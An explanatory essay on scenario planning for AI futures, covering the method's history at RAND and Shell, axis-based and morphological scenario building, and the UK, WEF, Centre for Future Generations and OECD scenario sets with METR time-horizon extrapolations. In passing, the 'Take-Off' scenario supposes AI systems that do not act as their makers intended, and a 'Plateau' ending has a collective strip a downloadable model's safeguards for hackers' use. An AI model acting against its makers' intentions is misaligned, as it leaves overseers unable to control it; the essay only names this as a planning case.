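# Scenario planning for AI futures

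## What a scenario is, and where the method came from

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions when nobody can confidently predict the future. Planners describe a few different futures in some detail, then ask how a decision they face today would turn out in each. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation (a research institute that advised the military) in the 1950s, and its move into business to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. Governments and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence. A power station or a school curriculum that a government approves in 2026 will still be there in 2030, and informed people disagree widely about what AI will be able to do by then.

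### Scenario, forecast and projection

A finance ministry deciding what to assume about AI in 2030 could use a projection. Its statisticians would measure a trend, such as spending on data centres, and extend it on the assumption that the trend will continue. The Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* contrasts projection with a normative approach, in which the analyst picks a future worth reaching or avoiding and works out what sequence of events would lead there.

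A forecast adds a claim about likelihood. "There is a 30% chance that AI systems will do most of a junior programmer's work by the end of 2030" is a forecast, because anyone can check the outcome in January 2031 and, over many forecasts, score the forecaster. A conditional forecast gives the likelihood of an outcome if a given scenario happens, such as the chance of high unemployment if AI progress continues at its present rate.

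A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go. Planners write scenarios to test decisions rather than to predict what will happen, so they don't score them for accuracy. If a ministry reads a scenario in which AI halves the demand for clerical staff by 2030, and that doesn't happen, the scenario may still have been useful because it showed that a tax plan depended on clerical wages.

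Scenarios differ because they rest on different assumptions about the critical uncertainties, the factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose direction nobody knows. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) lists six, including how quickly capabilities improve, how widely people use AI systems and whether countries cooperate.

Specialists don't all use these words the same way. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, quotes a 1991 complaint that few techniques in futures studies had caused so much confusion, and finds later scholars repeating it. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) usefully separates scenario development, which is writing the stories, from scenario planning, which is the whole study that the stories belong to. A published story about AI in 2030 is scenario development, and it becomes part of scenario planning when someone uses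 it to test a budget or a draft law.

### Kahn, Wack and the Shell scenarios

The method was already notorious through the work of Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, before Shell made it respectable. In *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn worked through hypothetical nuclear wars, estimating casualties and, as Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* recounts, describing how survivors would live and rebuild. In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, he defined a scenario as a description of "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". The sequence matters because it shows the analyst the branching points, where someone's choice changes what happens next. Planners now use the term "decision point" for a moment when an actor's choice, or a change of plan, makes a large difference to which future follows or how well the actor copes with it.

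Kahn's critics objected that such stories could be unrealistic enough to mislead. He replied that nobody was using them to predict, and that analysts who considered only the most probable events would miss much of what actually happens. But he still asked that a scenario start from a reasonable version of the present and that the people in it act as real decision-makers probably would.

Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold these methods to companies. *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022), a history based on company papers and British government archives, lists Shell as an early client. Shell's planning system at the time looked six years ahead and assumed that current trends would continue. Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French subsidiary, instead took two uncertainties about the French market, whether natural gas would be plentiful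 and whether the government would liberalise its oil regime, and combined them into four cases. In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), the first of his two *Harvard Business Review* articles, Wack judged the result a failure because combining two obvious uncertainties produced obvious, conflicting strategies and no help in choosing between them.

The exercise did teach him to look for what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to arrive. Anyone who sees heavy monsoon rain fall on the upper Ganges knows that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares about a week after the rain. Shell's planners looked for the equivalent in oil by studying the producing countries one at a time. To meet forecasts of Western demand, Saudi Arabia would have had to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, which would have earned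 it more than it could usefully spend. Iran could use the money, but its reserves would soon begin to shrink, so it stood to gain more from a higher price than from higher output. No country had both the oil to meet the forecasts and a reason to sell it. A squeeze on supply was therefore close to certain, though its date, its size and governments' responses remained uncertain.

Wack's team presented six scenarios to Shell's top management in September 1972. Three began with a supply disruption in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers came up for renegotiation. The other three assumed that enough oil would be available, and the team spelled out what each would require. One needed three miracles at once: great new finds in every oil province, producers willing to exhaust their reserves for money they could not use, and no war, accident or surge in demand that called for spare capacity.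 The directors took notice, but in the following months Wack found that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios.

For 1973 the planners made the disruption their starting assumption and named it "the Rapids". They added two "phantom" cases, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon. Bringing a new oil facility into service typically took five years. Planners call the time between deciding on an action and its taking effect the lead time.

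### What Shell foresaw, and what it missed

When Arab producers imposed their embargo in October 1973, Shell's planners had the mechanism right but the date wrong by about two years, and they did worse on price. Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, reviewed the planning documents for *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022). A January 1971 Shell study with "probabilistic" in its title had not allowed for oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. By January 1973, the highest scenario, called "Energy Crisis", reached $6.15. The scenario work, no doubt helped by two more years of news from the Middle East, had more than doubled the highest price Shell was prepared to consider, but that price was still too low. Turnbull records that prices quadrupled. Jefferson remembers privately guessing $10 to $12, though this is his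 own recollection fifty years later.

He also remembers that growth and inflation suffered more than Shell's operating companies had expected. One scenario, from 1971, cost the company money. In it, coal and nuclear power had a much larger share, and in 1973 Shell bought half of a nuclear reactor business, Gulf General Atomics. Some colleagues warned about construction times from the start. By 1981 Shell had concluded that it could not build the reactors profitably, and its partner bought it out. In *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus* (E&E News, 2020), critics said that Shell's planners had concentrated on climate change and overlooked the collapse in demand that a pandemic could bring.

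Historians doubt parts of the legend as well. Jenny Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), describes Wack and his follower Peter Schwartz as building a myth around the method, and argues that Shell used its scenarios partly to promote a view of the future in which oil companies remained central. Turnbull reports that another historian suspects the scenarios hardly affected Shell's operations, but concludes from Wack's papers that they did influence the company. The record supports the claim that the method led some of Shell's managers to take seriously, a year early, a kind of event that their forecasts left out, though it gave them no reliable date or price.

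### Schwartz and the other schools

Schwartz took the method from Shell to a consultancy, Global Business Network, in the 1980s and turned it into a procedure others could follow. The procedure in his 1991 book, *The Art of the Long View*, begins with a decision that somebody has to make. A group lists the forces that could affect the decision, ranks them by importance and uncertainty, and uses the top two as the axes of a two-by-two grid. For AI in 2030, one axis might be whether progress is fast or slow, and the other whether anyone can download the models or a few companies keep them to themselves. The group writes a story for each corner, tests the decision in all four, and chooses signposts, which are observable measures that show which scenario is coming about. A signpost is most useful when it has a trigger, a value at which people take an action they agreed on in advance.

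*The Current state of scenario development* lists this grid as one of about two dozen techniques. The grid belongs to the intuitive logics school, which relies on informed judgement about causes and usually attaches no probabilities. Doganova, in *The scenario method*, describes two other schools that developed alongside it. The probabilistic school extrapolates a trend, then adjusts it for events that could disturb it, each with an estimated likelihood and effect. A related technique is used to estimate how one event would change the chances of another. The French school, *la prospective*, began with the philosopher Gaston Berger and served public planning. Its practitioners use more formal procedures than Shell did and give more weight to the future that a country wants. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business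 Planning*, quote another writer's description of the resulting field as "methodological chaos" and do not expect that to change soon. The disagreement over whether to use probabilities continues in work on AI.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Whether probabilities help depends on the kind of ignorance the planner faces. Wack noticed that Shell's managers were baffled by his early scenarios but comfortable risking $50 million on a well that might be dry. In drilling, they had geological theory, records of similar rock formations and enough wells to spread their investment. They were dealing with risk, where the outcome is unknown but people can estimate the odds and broadly agree on how to do it.

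Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the odds, and sometimes not even on the list of possible outcomes. The technology publisher O'Reilly, in an essay on AI in 2026 and beyond, describes two readings of the AI investment boom. If AI is about to take over most cognitive work within the decade, companies that borrow hundreds of billions for data centres are being prudent. If it is a "normal technology", a view the essay takes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, the spending resembles the spending on surplus fibre-optic cable in 1999. Both camps know how much is being spent, but they disagree about which past cases, if any, are comparable, so they have no agreed record from which to calculate the odds.

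The Government Office for Science goes further, saying that more data or calculation cannot resolve this sort of uncertainty. That is somewhat too strong for AI, since a clear slowdown measured in 2027 would make a dramatic acceleration by 2030 much less plausible. But a ministry that has to settle its budget this year cannot wait for that measurement, so it needs a plan that is tolerable under more than one outcome.

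### Naming cases by outcome or by cause

The most familiar labels sort cases by outcome. In work on AI, a base case is one where the trends measured today continue at their present rate. An optimistic case has good consequences, and a pessimistic case has bad ones. A wild card is a single event, unlikely in any given year, that would change every case if it happened. These labels are easy to understand, and Wack thought a "surprise-free" case was essential because managers are likely to reject the whole set if it doesn't include their own view of the future.

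The other way is to name a scenario after what drives it. Readers can tell what to watch for from a name like "slow progress with open models", but not from "pessimistic case". Wack came to regret that his six scenarios of 1972 lacked such names, and he also thought six were too many. He began his second article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids* (1985), with another futurist's set of six, which he had found beautifully written but impenetrable.

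AI adds a further difficulty because people often use "optimistic" to mean fast, although speed and benefit are separate. Progress slows by 2030 in two of the British scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". Security measures contain most of the harm in "Slow Burn", but in "Open Frontier" adoption is wider, many workers lose their jobs and defences struggle. A ministry that assumed slow progress would be disappointing but safe would have prepared for weak growth but not for cyberattacks. In "Take-Off", a fast-progress scenario from the same set, substantial economic growth comes with severe danger from systems that do not act as their makers intended. Fast progress could also go well if the safeguards held and the gains spread widely.

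Naming cases for the course of progress avoids this confusion. In a breakthrough case, progress speeds up beyond the present trend. In a plateau case, the capabilities of the best systems stop improving or improve much more slowly. The outcome of either case may be good or bad for people.

### Capabilities, adoption and consequences

A usable AI scenario has to specify what the systems can do, how far people use them and what happens as a result. For example, being able to draft a routine tax assessment as well as a trained official is a capability. Adoption covers whether the tax office lets the system do this, for what share of cases and with how much checking. Lost jobs, faster refunds and a new kind of fraud are possible consequences, and the same level of use could lead to any of them.

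Capabilities and adoption can move separately. On the normal-technology view, even very capable systems would take decades to spread because of integration costs, regulation and the practical difficulties of real workplaces. The Government Office for Science expects that firms would keep finding new ways to build AI into products even if progress slowed sharply. Disillusionment, meaning a fall in expectations, funding or adoption, can occur with or without a plateau in capabilities. When the office revised its scenarios in 2026, it separated job losses from adoption, which it had previously treated together, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with its effect on employment.

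### The time horizon

For capabilities there is a measure that planners can put on a chart. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a system a set of tasks, mostly in software, for which it has times or estimates of how long a skilled person would need. Systems nearly always succeed at the short tasks and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. This is the 50% time horizon. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* the horizon, the curve has the form

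success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β describes how steeply success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the rate is one half. The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double as new systems appear. The Government Office for Science, citing METR, gives a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

A 12-hour horizon refers to the time a person would take to do a task, and the system may finish in minutes. Work of that length still needs supervision, because the system succeeds only half the time. With β set to 1 for illustration, it succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of 3 hours or less, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 7 minutes or less. If failures are independent, it would get a job of three 12-hour tasks in a row right one time in eight.

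The horizon is measured on software tasks, which have clear goals and quick feedback, so it may not carry over to tax administration or hospital work, where instructions are vague and mistakes surface late. The office warns that the figure does not imply equal autonomy in other fields. Once a system completes nearly all the longest tasks in the set, METR can also give only a minimum for its horizon, with little basis for saying how much longer it is.

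## How a set of AI scenarios is built

Suppose a finance ministry wants to know whether its tax forecasts to 2030 can still assume that the number of clerical workers and their wages will stay the same. This question is a better starting point for a set of scenarios than "the future of AI" because it contains a decision and a date, so planners can tell which facts about AI matter to them and how much could change by then.

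They then list whatever might change the answer: what AI systems will be able to do, what they will cost, whether the law will require a human signature, whether clerks who lose their jobs find new ones, and where the companies that sell the systems pay tax. These lists get long. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) started with 27 factors for its first AI scenarios, built in 2023, according to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025).

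The planners rank the factors by importance and uncertainty, as in Schwartz's procedure. They include important, fairly certain factors in every scenario as background, much like Wack's predetermined elements. In 2023 GO-Science treated it as fairly certain that the best models would keep improving for a few years and that a few companies would stay at or near the front. Planners drop factors that would barely change the answer. The remaining factors are the critical uncertainties, and planners usually group related ones. GO-Science sorted its 27 factors into five groups.

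The ranking depends on who will use the scenarios. When the UK's health department adapted the office's 2026 scenarios, it assumed that AI capability would be high rather than keeping it as an uncertainty, because it wanted to know how the health service would deploy and govern such systems. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, left job losses out of its main factors because they follow largely from what AI can do. The UK office gave job losses their own axis, which is the better choice for a ministry worried about income tax revenue.

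For each critical uncertainty, the planners write down two extreme outcomes that are both possible by the date. The line between them is an axis. The planners then combine positions on the axes, discard contradictory combinations, choose a handful of the rest and write a story for each. How hard this is depends mostly on the number of axes.

### Two axes and four futures

Two axes give only four combinations, so a group can write up all of them. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses the pace of AI progress and the readiness of the workforce as its axes. Readiness here means how widely workers have the skills for an economy that runs on AI.

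| | Many workers ready | Few workers ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Exponential AI progress** | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| **Incremental AI progress** | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

In Supercharged Progress, world economic growth approaches 10% a year and people supervise large numbers of AI agents, but many occupations still disappear. In The Age of Displacement, employers who cannot find skilled staff automate instead, and unemployment jumps. In the Co-Pilot Economy, people mostly use AI to do their existing jobs better. In Stalled Progress, the gains stay with the businesses and places that have AI expertise, while routine jobs disappear and manual trades become more valuable.

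A minister can see at a glance from this grid that the same technology leads to different labour markets depending on what workers can do. The World Economic Forum also lists indicators with their current values, such as unemployment at 5% and 23% of businesses scaling up their use of AI agents, and uses arrows to show which way each would move in each future. But it found no standard global measure of AI skills, so one of its two axes has no baseline. It measures AI capability by the average score of the top five models on a test that mixes text and images. That average is already 84.2 out of 100, so it has little room to rise, and exponential and incremental progress could soon look the same.

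### When two axes mislead

The grid works best when the axes are independent, and these two probably aren't. If progress is fast, a course that prepares clerks for slow change may be out of date before they finish it. The Forum's account of Supercharged Progress depends on a radical redesign of education and training before 2030.

Suppose, for illustration, that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that the chance of a widely ready workforce is 60% if progress is slow and 20% if it is fast. The Age of Displacement then has a 40% chance, the Co-Pilot Economy 30%, Stalled Progress 20% and Supercharged Progress 10%, although the grid shows all four in boxes of the same size. Faster progress could instead make a ready workforce more likely, if better AI turned out to be better at teaching people. If the two axes were perfectly correlated, only two of the four futures would be possible.

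A third factor may also matter more than either axis. Two of the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, have the same level of AI capability. Unemployment stays stable in the first but reaches recession levels in the second, where income-tax revenue also falls. The skills of the workforce explain little of this difference. Law, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth. In Transformation Economy, employers automate wherever they can, two American companies supply most of the market, and much of the profit goes abroad. A finance ministry that relied on the Forum's grid might conclude that retraining clerks would protect its revenue, without considering where the profits from replacing them would be taxed.

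Adding that question as a third yes-or-no axis would double the combinations to eight, and a fourth axis would make sixteen. Sixteen scenarios are too many for most readers, so planners who use more than two axes need an orderly way to discard most of the combinations.

### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis is one way to build a set of scenarios. Planners list the possible states of each factor, then work out which states can go together. GO-Science combined this method with workshops for its 2023 set, drawing on more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government.

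The five groups of factors became five axes: AI capability, access to the systems, safety, how much people use AI, and global cooperation. Each had two extremes. On access, for instance, large technology companies kept control at one end, while start-ups and open-source developers ran their own systems at the other. GO-Science called this an "unrealistically binary simplification" but accepted it to get a manageable list. Five axes with two positions each give 32 combinations. The team tested every extreme against every other and removed the combinations that looked implausible or incoherent. Thirteen were left, and experts voted to help choose the final five.

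If two particular extremes can't coexist, every combination that contains both is eliminated, which is a quarter of the total, or 8 of the 32. To eliminate 19 combinations this way, the team must have rejected at least three pairs.

Checking pairs saves work when there are many combinations. With only 32, it takes 40 judgements, so planners could read through all the combinations instead. The office's 2026 edition uses six uncertainties, each on a scale from 1 to 5, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, possible combinations. Six uncertainties make 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 possible pairings of scores, so checking them all takes 375 judgements, which is tedious but possible.

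### A consistency check by hand

One way to start is to pair the extremes of two of the 2026 scales, adoption and labour displacement. Low adoption fits easily with low displacement, and high adoption with high displacement. High adoption with low displacement is also possible, if AI mostly helps people do their jobs and creates new ones. Low adoption with high displacement is doubtful, because employers can hardly replace large numbers of workers with systems that they use for a few tasks and supervise closely.

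The Government Office for Science agrees that significant displacement would require higher adoption, but adds that uneven adoption could still eliminate many jobs. A few very large employers might automate while everyone else held back. A planner therefore has to decide how strict to be, and two sensible people could decide differently. Ruling out only the most extreme pairing, adoption at 1 with displacement at 5, removes 625 combinations, because the other four scales can be combined in 5⁴ ways. Ruling out every pairing of adoption at 1 or 2 with displacement at 4 or 5 removes 2,500 and leaves 13,125.

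The check doesn't work for other pairs, because it tests whether two conditions can hold in the same year, whereas in a story one can lead to the other. Poor security could lead to strong global cooperation, for example, if a run of serious accidents persuaded governments to cooperate, as happens in Augmented Growth. A planner who rejected this pair as contradictory, because common safety standards depend on cooperation, would lose a plausible route to a good outcome. It is therefore safer to keep doubtful pairs until someone has tried to write the story.

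### The five scenarios of 2026

The office's five scenarios for 2030 have these scores:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
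| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score can be bad news, because a 5 for displacement means that AI is replacing large numbers of workers. Even a 1 for capability means that systems are well ahead of those of 2026, and a 1 for adoption means that businesses and individuals use AI regularly.

Planners can use the scores to decide which scenarios to use. Transformation Economy and Take-Off differ sharply in security but by only one point in adoption and displacement, and not at all in cooperation, so an employment ministry would learn less from working through both than a security ministry would.

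The scores also show two gaps in the set. In every scenario where capability is 3 or more, adoption is at least 4. The Government Office for Science says it generally assumed that more capable systems would be more widely used, and warns that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could prevent this. So the set has no scenario for the "normal technology" view, in which very capable systems spread slowly. A planner who takes that view seriously would have to add one, perhaps with capability at 4 and adoption and displacement both at 1, which would pass the check above. The set also has no scenario in which highly capable systems are open to nearly everyone, because access scores 5 only in Open Frontier, where progress has slowed.

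### Why British policy is left out

Neither edition includes new policies that the UK government might introduce, an approach GO-Science calls "policy off". If a scenario already included a British licensing scheme for powerful models, an official testing such a scheme would have no version of that future without it for comparison.

Leaving out government action makes the scenarios less realistic and, in the 2023 set, gloomier. GO-Science thought it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Most of its experts believed that a good outcome would need government action, so the team left out any largely benign scenario. The share of bad outcomes in the set therefore doesn't show how likely they are.

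The rule is also hard to apply consistently. In the Government Office for Science's scenario Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes countries agree on shared safety standards. The UK belongs to Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance, so it is hard to imagine this agreement without a decision by the British government. An official using the scenario to test a British proposal for international standards would first have to remove the agreement.

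### Keeping speed apart from outcome

The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis with more factors and fewer positions for each. It began with 25 factors and kept nine that were relevant to important decisions and as independent of one another as possible. It turned each into a statement that is either true or false. For example, "Automated AI research" is true if AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. The nine statements give 512 combinations.

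Staff looked for contradictions among pairs and triplets. They ruled out an escalating race between the US and China without automated AI research, reasoning that AI would not become enough of a national security priority. That decision removes 128 combinations. It is open to challenge, because in June 2026 the Government Office for Science said governments around the world were already treating AI as a matter of national security, while developers were using AI for only parts of their research.

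The Centre for Future Generations also ruled out a combination of three conditions: one developer at least a year ahead of all its rivals, an American lead over China of less than a year, and no international agreement. The first two contradict each other if the leading developer is American, but not if it is Chinese, because an American company that has fallen behind is also "less than a year ahead". The exclusion therefore depends on assuming an American leader, which is easy to miss in a list of ones and zeros.

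The Centre left out some combinations for editorial reasons. It considered it plausible that powerful models anyone can download would not lead to large-scale misuse, but omitted that combination because the set had to stay small and scenarios with misuse seemed more useful to policymakers. Readers who don't know this could assume the missing combination is impossible.

The Centre for Future Generations grouped what remained, revised it with experts, and settled on five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The Centre's *The future of AI* sorts them by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two endings, which describe the consequences separately from these two axes, so a reader can see slow progress turn out in more than one way.

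In one ending of Plateau, "A bright winter", AI shares fall but useful tools stay cheap and people have time to adapt. In the other, "Decentralised mayhem", a research collective breaks the safeguards on a downloadable model, and hackers then use uncensored versions of it to attack companies and local governments. Pairing these endings is a good way to counter the assumption that slow progress is safe, but they differ in AI capability as well as in outcome. They diverge when a leading company finishes an enormous training run, which disappoints in the good ending and succeeds in the bad one. A cleaner comparison would use the same model in both endings and vary only whether its safeguards held.

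The Centre built the scenarios from nine factors, so the two axes are best treated as a map for readers. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the Centre's paper on the same set, warns that the axes are "not precisely defined" and that the scenarios' positions on them are approximate.

### Who chooses, and what they overlook

All of these steps depend on the participants, and the choice of participants affects which factors reach the list. The World Economic Forum consulted corporate chief strategy officers and other experts, and its scenarios are about talent and business strategy. The Centre for Future Generations kept people with direct industry ties out of its group of 20 to protect its independence, and so gave up some first-hand knowledge of the companies it was writing about.

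Expert groups also overlap. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience both contributed to the think tank's scenarios and advised on or reviewed the British set of 2026. This is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means that when two sets agree, a planner shouldn't count them as two independent opinions.

Outside reviewers can still correct a team's assumptions. The Centre for Future Generations had assumed that its arms race scenario would end in acute conflict. Reviewers argued that the rivals might instead hold back and settle into a long, divided standoff, so the Centre wrote both endings.

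Voting brings a different risk, because people asked to choose interesting cases will probably favour a vivid disaster over a year of moderate progress. The experts who voted in 2023 helped to pick cases that were, in GO-Science's words, "sufficiently diverse and interesting". No scenario scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation, so the set left out the upper part of one of its axes. The voting may have caused this gap, but so could the team's decision to exclude benign futures. A simple precaution is to let people vote only among sets that include both ends of every axis.

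A vote can only choose among the factors that someone has listed. The 2023 axis for access ran from large technology companies to start-ups and open-source developers. It did not include countries, although one of the stories included authoritarian states with their own systems. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost a fraction of what Western competitors spent. The Government Office for Science now describes China as the leader in models that anyone can download, and its 2026 axis covers competition between countries as well as companies.

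### What had changed by 2026

GO-Science prepared its first set of scenarios quickly, for an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and warned that parts of it might soon become dated. The report is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025. At the low end of its capability scale, AI systems only respond when a person calls on them. By June 2026, GO-Science was describing agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little human help, so the low end of the old scale was no longer a possible future.

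The office kept most of the structure but rewrote all the evidence and every story. It moved constraints such as computing power and data from the access group to capability. It also separated labour displacement from adoption, which fixed an inconsistency. The 2023 team had put jobs and use on a single axis, so it had no pair of scores to compare. Its scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce" combined serious job losses with a score of only 3 for use. The successor, Transformation Economy, has a score of 5 for adoption, because job losses on that scale would require many firms to adopt AI.

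Other scores changed with the stories. "AI 'Wild West'" became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1, so it now represents a slowdown. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" became Take-Off, and its safety score fell from 4 to 1. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn, with wider access. The office's comparison of the two editions lists the new access score as 2, but the scenario itself lists it as 3. The ends of the scales also moved, so a capability score of 3 in 2026 means something different from a 3 in 2023.

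The revision improved the balance of the set by adding Augmented Growth, which has the strong cooperation and mostly good outcome that the first set lacked. To make room, the office merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into Take-Off. That older scenario had scored 5 for capability, 5 for access and only 2 for use, so it covered both gaps in the present set.

How quickly a set of scenarios becomes outdated also depends on whether it sets out events year by year. The Centre for Future Generations wrote its scenarios this way, with a content cut-off of April 2025. In its Plateau scenario, American investment stalls, and by late 2026 a shortage of funding is holding back the training of larger models. The Government Office for Science reports that outside funding for AI companies grew by more than 200% in 2025. A plateau could still come later, but the published sequence of events leading to it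 no longer fits the facts. The office avoids some of this problem in its own scenarios by concentrating on outcomes in 2030, but this gives readers fewer dated events to watch for.

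## The base case and how to extend a trend

The base case is the scenario in which nothing unusual happens, and planners compare the other scenarios with it. A transport ministry can write one by assuming that traffic will keep growing as it has for the past ten years. For AI, "no change" can mean at least three things, which lead to very different budgets.

The base case can mean constant capabilities, where the best systems of 2030 do what the best systems do now. A finance ministry that leaves AI out of its tax forecast is assuming this, often without noticing. It can also mean that capabilities keep improving as fast as they have been, or that companies keep raising their spending on chips and data centres by the same percentage each year. In that last case, capabilities keep improving at the same rate only if each increase in spending brings as much improvement as the last one did.

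Suppose the best system has a 12-hour time horizon and the doubling time has been seven months. If capabilities stay constant, the horizon will still be 12 hours after four years. If the growth rate stays constant, the horizon will be nearly 1,400 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. If investment keeps growing but returns fall, so that each doubling takes 14 months, it will be about 130 hours, or just over three weeks of work. A planner who assumes a constant growth rate, as in most work on AI, should say so, because many readers will assume one of the other two cases.

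### The OECD's four trajectories

In February 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, published four scenarios for the pace of AI progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) calls them Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates, and uses information up to October 2025. It gives no probabilities because the experts consulted had little confidence in their own predictions.

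The stories came mainly from research literature and interviews. To make them concrete, the team also extended the trend in METR's time horizon in four ways. Each starts from 137 minutes, METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5, and a doubling time of seven months. (The paper's text gives 217 minutes at one point, probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.) In Progress Stalls, the horizon doubles once more and levels off. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. In Progress Continues, the doubling time stays at seven months, and in Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

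If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as its predecessor, the time needed for *n* doublings is

*d* + *dr* + *dr*² + … + *dr*ⁿ⁻¹ = *d*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

or simply *nd* when *r* = 1. From October 2025 to June 2030 is 56 months. With *r* = 1, that is enough for eight doublings, and 137 minutes doubled eight times is about 35,000 minutes, or 24 days. For Progress Slows, setting 7(1 − 1.3ⁿ)/(1 − 1.3) equal to 56 gives 1.3ⁿ = 3.4, so *n* is about 4.7. For Progress Accelerates, the same step gives 0.9ⁿ = 0.2, and *n* is about 15.3.

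| Case | *r* | Doublings by mid-2030 | Horizon in hours | As the OECD paper states it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | – | 1 | 4.6 | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | 1.3 | 4.7 | 58 | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | 1 | 8 | 585 | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | 0.9 | 15.3 | about 90,000 | more than 1 month |

In the last column, Hobbs and colleagues convert minutes to days at 24 hours a day, but the horizon measures human working time. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), so "24 days" is about three and a half months of full-time work, and "2 days" is more than a week. An official who took the base case to mean that AI could do a job of 24 working days by 2030 would underestimate the projected horizon threefold.

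The paper stops its projection at one month (43,830 minutes), on the grounds that the measure probably means little beyond that. The formula also fails if it is extended too far. When *r* is 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 7/(1 − 0.9), or 70 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in August 2031. Nothing real can do this, so the formula for acceleration is only useful for a few years. It is also very sensitive to *r*. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and calculate that the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% quicker, in 2034 if it were 3% quicker, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

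Progress Continues extrapolates trends for seven kinds of task, including software. For driving, it starts from 93 minutes without human intervention and a doubling time of 20 months. For using a computer to reach a goal, it starts from under 2 minutes and a doubling time of 4 months. By mid-2030, the scenario therefore has cars that drive for about a day without help and computer-using systems that can do jobs of more than a month. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the source of these figures, warns that the data for many of the tasks outside software are less robust. A ministry interested in clerical work would want the computer-use figure, which has the lower starting point and the weaker evidence.

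The paper also rates each case on nine abilities, from language to handling objects, where 5 is human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all of them. Progress Continues involves more change than its name suggests, with six abilities reaching 4 and only social interaction and the two physical abilities at 3. People still set the goals and limits, but the systems work within them largely by themselves.

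### How the cases compare with later measurements

METR has measured several newer systems. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took the values below from METR's data file in October 2026, after METR corrected a statistical error in March.

| System | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
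| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Progress Stalls has a ceiling of 274 minutes, and Opus 4.5's scores did not clearly rule the case out before the OECD published it. The OECD team used METR's old set of tasks, on which GPT-5 scored 138 minutes and Opus 4.5 scored 289, barely above the ceiling. METR had just replaced that set when it published its January table (METR, 2026), in which Opus 4.5 scored 320 minutes before the correction. GPT-5 scored 214 minutes on the new set, so the equivalent ceiling is 428 minutes, or about 7 hours, and Opus 4.5 falls short of it.

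Opus 4.6 passed the adjusted ceiling in February 2026, the month the paper came out, but its interval extends down to 5.3 hours, so that measurement alone isn't conclusive. The interval for the early version of Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, entirely above the ceiling. Progress Stalls was therefore out of date at about the time of publication, at least as a description of AI performance on METR's tasks. Progress could still plateau later, at a higher level.

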